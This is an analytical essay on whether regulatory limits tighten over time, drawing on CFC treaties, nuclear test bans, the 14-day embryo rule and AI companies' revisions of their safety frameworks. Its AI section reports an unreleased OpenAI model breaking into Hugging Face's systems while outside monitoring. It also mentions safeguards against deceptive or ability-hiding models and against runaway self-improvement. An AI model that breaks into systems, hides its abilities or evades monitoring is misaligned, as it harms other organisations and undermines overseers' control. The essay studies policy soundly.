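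A limit can also last because everyone expects everyone else to keep to it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they thought the other person would choose it, though other places would have served as well. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and argued in 1960 that limits in war work in a similar way. "No gas" is a stable rule because both sides can recognise it without discussion, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

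A limit set at a focal point is hard to loosen, because once an army uses a little gas there is no obvious place to stop. But the focal point can also make the limit hard to tighten. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is easy to recognise, but if a rule gives officers at least ten minutes to consider an AI system's recommendation, somebody will ask why it isn't eight or fifteen. Governments might keep the ban for decades without ever agreeing on a minimum time.

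### From a 50% cut in CFCs to a phase-out

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The first limits reduced the pressure for further ones. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and many Americans assumed that this had solved the problem. In 1980 the European Community capped its members' production capacity well above what their factories were making. Uses other than spray cans kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its earlier peak.

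The next limit led to stricter ones within three years. Under the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, industrial countries had to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This wasn't enough to protect the ozone layer, because one of the most common CFCs lasts about a century in the atmosphere and would have kept building up even at half the old emissions. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, with narrow exceptions, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

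The treaty's procedure for adjusting its limits made them easier to tighten. To tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, the parties needed at most a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of their combined consumption. The new schedule bound every party, including any that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it. Adding a chemical to the list required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The faster CFC schedule of 1990 took effect in March 1991, while the amendment from the same meeting did not take effect until August 1992.

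Suppose 20 countries each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a stricter limit. The chance that all of them accept it is about 12%, but the chance that at least 14 do is over 99%. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have in practice decided by consensus, but a government has less reason to hold out if it knows the others can outvote it.

The Montreal Protocol required its parties to review its limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the negotiators were not yet certain what caused it. In March 1988 a NASA-organised panel blamed chlorine from human activity and found that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont was developing substitutes, and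 stricter limits would give it a market for them.

One group of substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though less, and another consisted of powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added limits on the first group in 1992 and on the second in 2016. Both limits addressed substitution, as the naval powers' cap on cruisers had.

It is hard to know how much of this the 1987 limit caused. Without it, the Antarctic evidence would still have alarmed governments, and they might have gone straight to a phase-out. But they would have had to negotiate the whole treaty first, since the American ban on spray cans gave them nothing comparable to build on.

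### Nuclear tests move underground

By the end of 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had conducted about 540 nuclear tests, most of them in the atmosphere. Scientists were finding radioactive fallout in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them tested in those places again, but from 1964 to 1992 they conducted about 1,200 underground tests, more than twice their total for all tests through 1962. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

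In the treaty's preamble, the three governments said they were seeking an end to all tests. They failed to agree on a complete ban in 1963 partly because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake from a distance. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

Public pressure to limit testing fell after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because underground tests released far less of the fallout that had frightened people. President John F. Kennedy had also promised a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests to win over his military chiefs and doubtful senators. Melvin Laird made a similar bargain over SALT nine years later.

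The treaty was also hard to change because each of the three original parties could veto an amendment. In January 1991 other members forced a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the extension, and the conference ended without agreement.

Governments made progress only when circumstances changed. The Cold War ended, and seismologists became better at telling explosions from earthquakes. Computer simulations also gave the United States another way to check that its weapons worked, so it lost less by giving up testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban.

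By 2025, 178 countries had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it had not entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it had not done so or had withdrawn. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Still, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025, so the treaty may have strengthened a norm without becoming law.

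The 1963 partial ban probably did not prevent a complete one, since the dispute over inspections would have remained, and it spared people a great deal of fallout. But the number of underground tests gives reason to doubt that a first agreement will lead quickly to a second. Because the treaty removed the most visible harm, the public had much less reason to demand further limits.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

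In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended letting scientists study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the embryo forms the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future axis, and can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

Warnock's supporters wanted the 14-day limit to make research within it acceptable, and it probably did. In February 1985 members of the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned all embryo research, though the bill ran out of time. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. Scientists and patients had campaigned hard between the votes, so the limit doesn't explain the whole change. But it gave uneasy politicians a way to approve some research without appearing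 to approve all of it. Critics of AI red lines fear that they will legitimize what they don't prohibit in a similar way.

For decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week, so the 14-day limit hardly restricted research. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited research and said regulators could consider them case by case. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024. Neither country had changed its law by the end of 2025.

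Anchoring may partly explain the choice of 28 days, exactly twice the old limit. But supporters also have a scientific reason for this limit, as researchers can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Schelling's argument applies here too, since opponents can ask why anyone who accepts 28 days would refuse 35.

The 14-day rule on embryo research looks very durable if one counts from 1984 but much less so from 2016, because before then nobody could reach the limit and it was under little strain. Companies likewise wrote their first AI capability thresholds when no model was close to the more dangerous levels.

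### How AI companies have changed their thresholds

Three leading companies have revised their thresholds and the commitments tied to them several times since the start of 2025. They can do this more easily than governments can change a treaty because they don't need anyone else's consent.

| Date | Company | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed | Conditional on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
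| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Measures against deceptive AI | None identified | Yes, in part |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Work on tests for models that hide their abilities | Persuasion; the old cap on risk | Yes, in part |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | None identified | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | No |
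| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A threshold for harmful manipulation | None identified | No new condition identified |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Yes |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | A new type of capability level; a stricter security standard | None identified | No new condition identified |
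| July 2026 | Anthropic | Duty to disclose that a report has redactions | Fewer staff see the full report; a narrower reading of one threshold | No new condition |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory monitoring; extra safeguards for its most capable model | None identified | No new condition identified |

Anthropic made the largest single change in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

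Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't settle how dangerous they were. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report on protecting models from theft had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

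Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Semafor quoted one of its executives telling *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its promise.

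The timing resembles that of the 14-day rule. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company had made its promise to pause when the danger was remote, and reconsidered it as its models approached the level at which keeping it might become burdensome. In its defence, Anthropic rejected the less visible option of defining the higher safeguards so that it could comply easily.

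Anthropic replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and will delay until it has done so. If one rival adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. These commitments don't require Anthropic to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

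Promises like these can hold an industry at a high standard or leave it at a low one. If two companies each promise to be strict when they can see that the other is, they will stay strict if both start that way, but if both start lax, neither has promised to move first. Such promises also depend on good information. If a company has four careful rivals and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Treaty inspections could supply that evidence, so even a treaty with a narrow red line might make stricter promises easier to keep.

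Anthropic's later changes were smaller. In April it tightened the policy by giving the trust that oversees the company the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it stated that it would not count its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate was constant or slowing. For example, the threshold would not apply if a shortage of computer chips would have halved the rate of progress and AI tools restored it. Anthropic's reasoning is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect that.

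OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It now said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit already applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI also said it would adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release only after confirming that the danger had changed, and that it would disclose the adjustment publicly.

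In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Neither company was following a settled industry view of what a threshold should cover.

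OpenAI tightened its practices in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be nearing the critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. It also required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, which would add roughly $100 million to a $500 million computing bill for such training.

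The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been under this monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated it. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and required stronger safeguards. Later that month it went further, saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration.

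Google DeepMind's changes to its framework have mostly been additions. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside its existing thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers these levels and a stricter security standard improvements, but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. In the framework's February 2025 version, the company had also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Adding a threshold commits the company to fairly little if it can decide later what to do when a model reaches it.

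### What companies did outside their written rules

A company can act more cautiously even after loosening its own rules. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the decision, citing an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He still opposes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

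This fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, that it wanted binding rules for everyone rather than a promise that bound only itself. A company that wanted credit for caution without an obligation might say the same thing. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

The original policies did help create institutions, as supporters of a first limit would hope. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents. However, these laws mostly require companies to publish a framework for severe risks and leave much of the choice of thresholds to them, so a company can loosen its limits and still comply.

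Softer goals have sometimes moved faster. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Because the company both set the goal and judged the result, this is modest evidence that a published target can produce work even when missing it carries no penalty.

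### Features that went with tightening

The procedure for tightening the CFC limits was easy, scientific reviews were regular, and a large producer could profit from stricter rules. Under the test ban, each original party could veto changes, and weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. The ban's members agreed on a broader treaty only after verification had improved and simulations could partly replace tests.

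Visible harm also made it easier to tighten limits. The ozone hole over Antarctica kept growing after the 1987 Montreal Protocol, while fallout declined after the 1963 test ban. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after a model broke into another company's systems. AI red lines may resemble the test ban. If they prevented the most frightening incidents, voters would have less reason to demand rules about slower harms, such as dependence on chatbots. Compulsory incident reports could make those harms visible.

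Governments could copy the Montreal procedure and let a two-thirds majority tighten an AI capability threshold. If they required unanimity to loosen it, they would create a ratchet, meaning a limit that is easy to tighten and very hard to loosen. But this would also make it hard to correct a limit that was too strict. Anthropic could quickly correct its overly broad biological threshold, but a treaty with the same wording might ban harmless systems for years. Governments that foresaw this might insist on a very weak first limit or refuse to sign.

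Reviews of AI limits would have to be more frequent than those under the Montreal Protocol. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a treaty body that met every four years could miss several generations of models. Reviews are also useful only if developers have an alternative to switch to. Industry could give up CFCs at a bearable cost because substitutes were available, but AI developers have no equivalent yet.

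We can't tell from these cases how often limits tighten. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and they discuss the 14-day rule because it is under pressure, so neither is a typical limit. Even if these were four randomly chosen limits and two had tightened, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of limits that tighten would run from about 7% to 93%. A proper estimate would need a complete list, such as every treaty in one field that set a limit between 1950 and 2000, and a record of what happened to each one.
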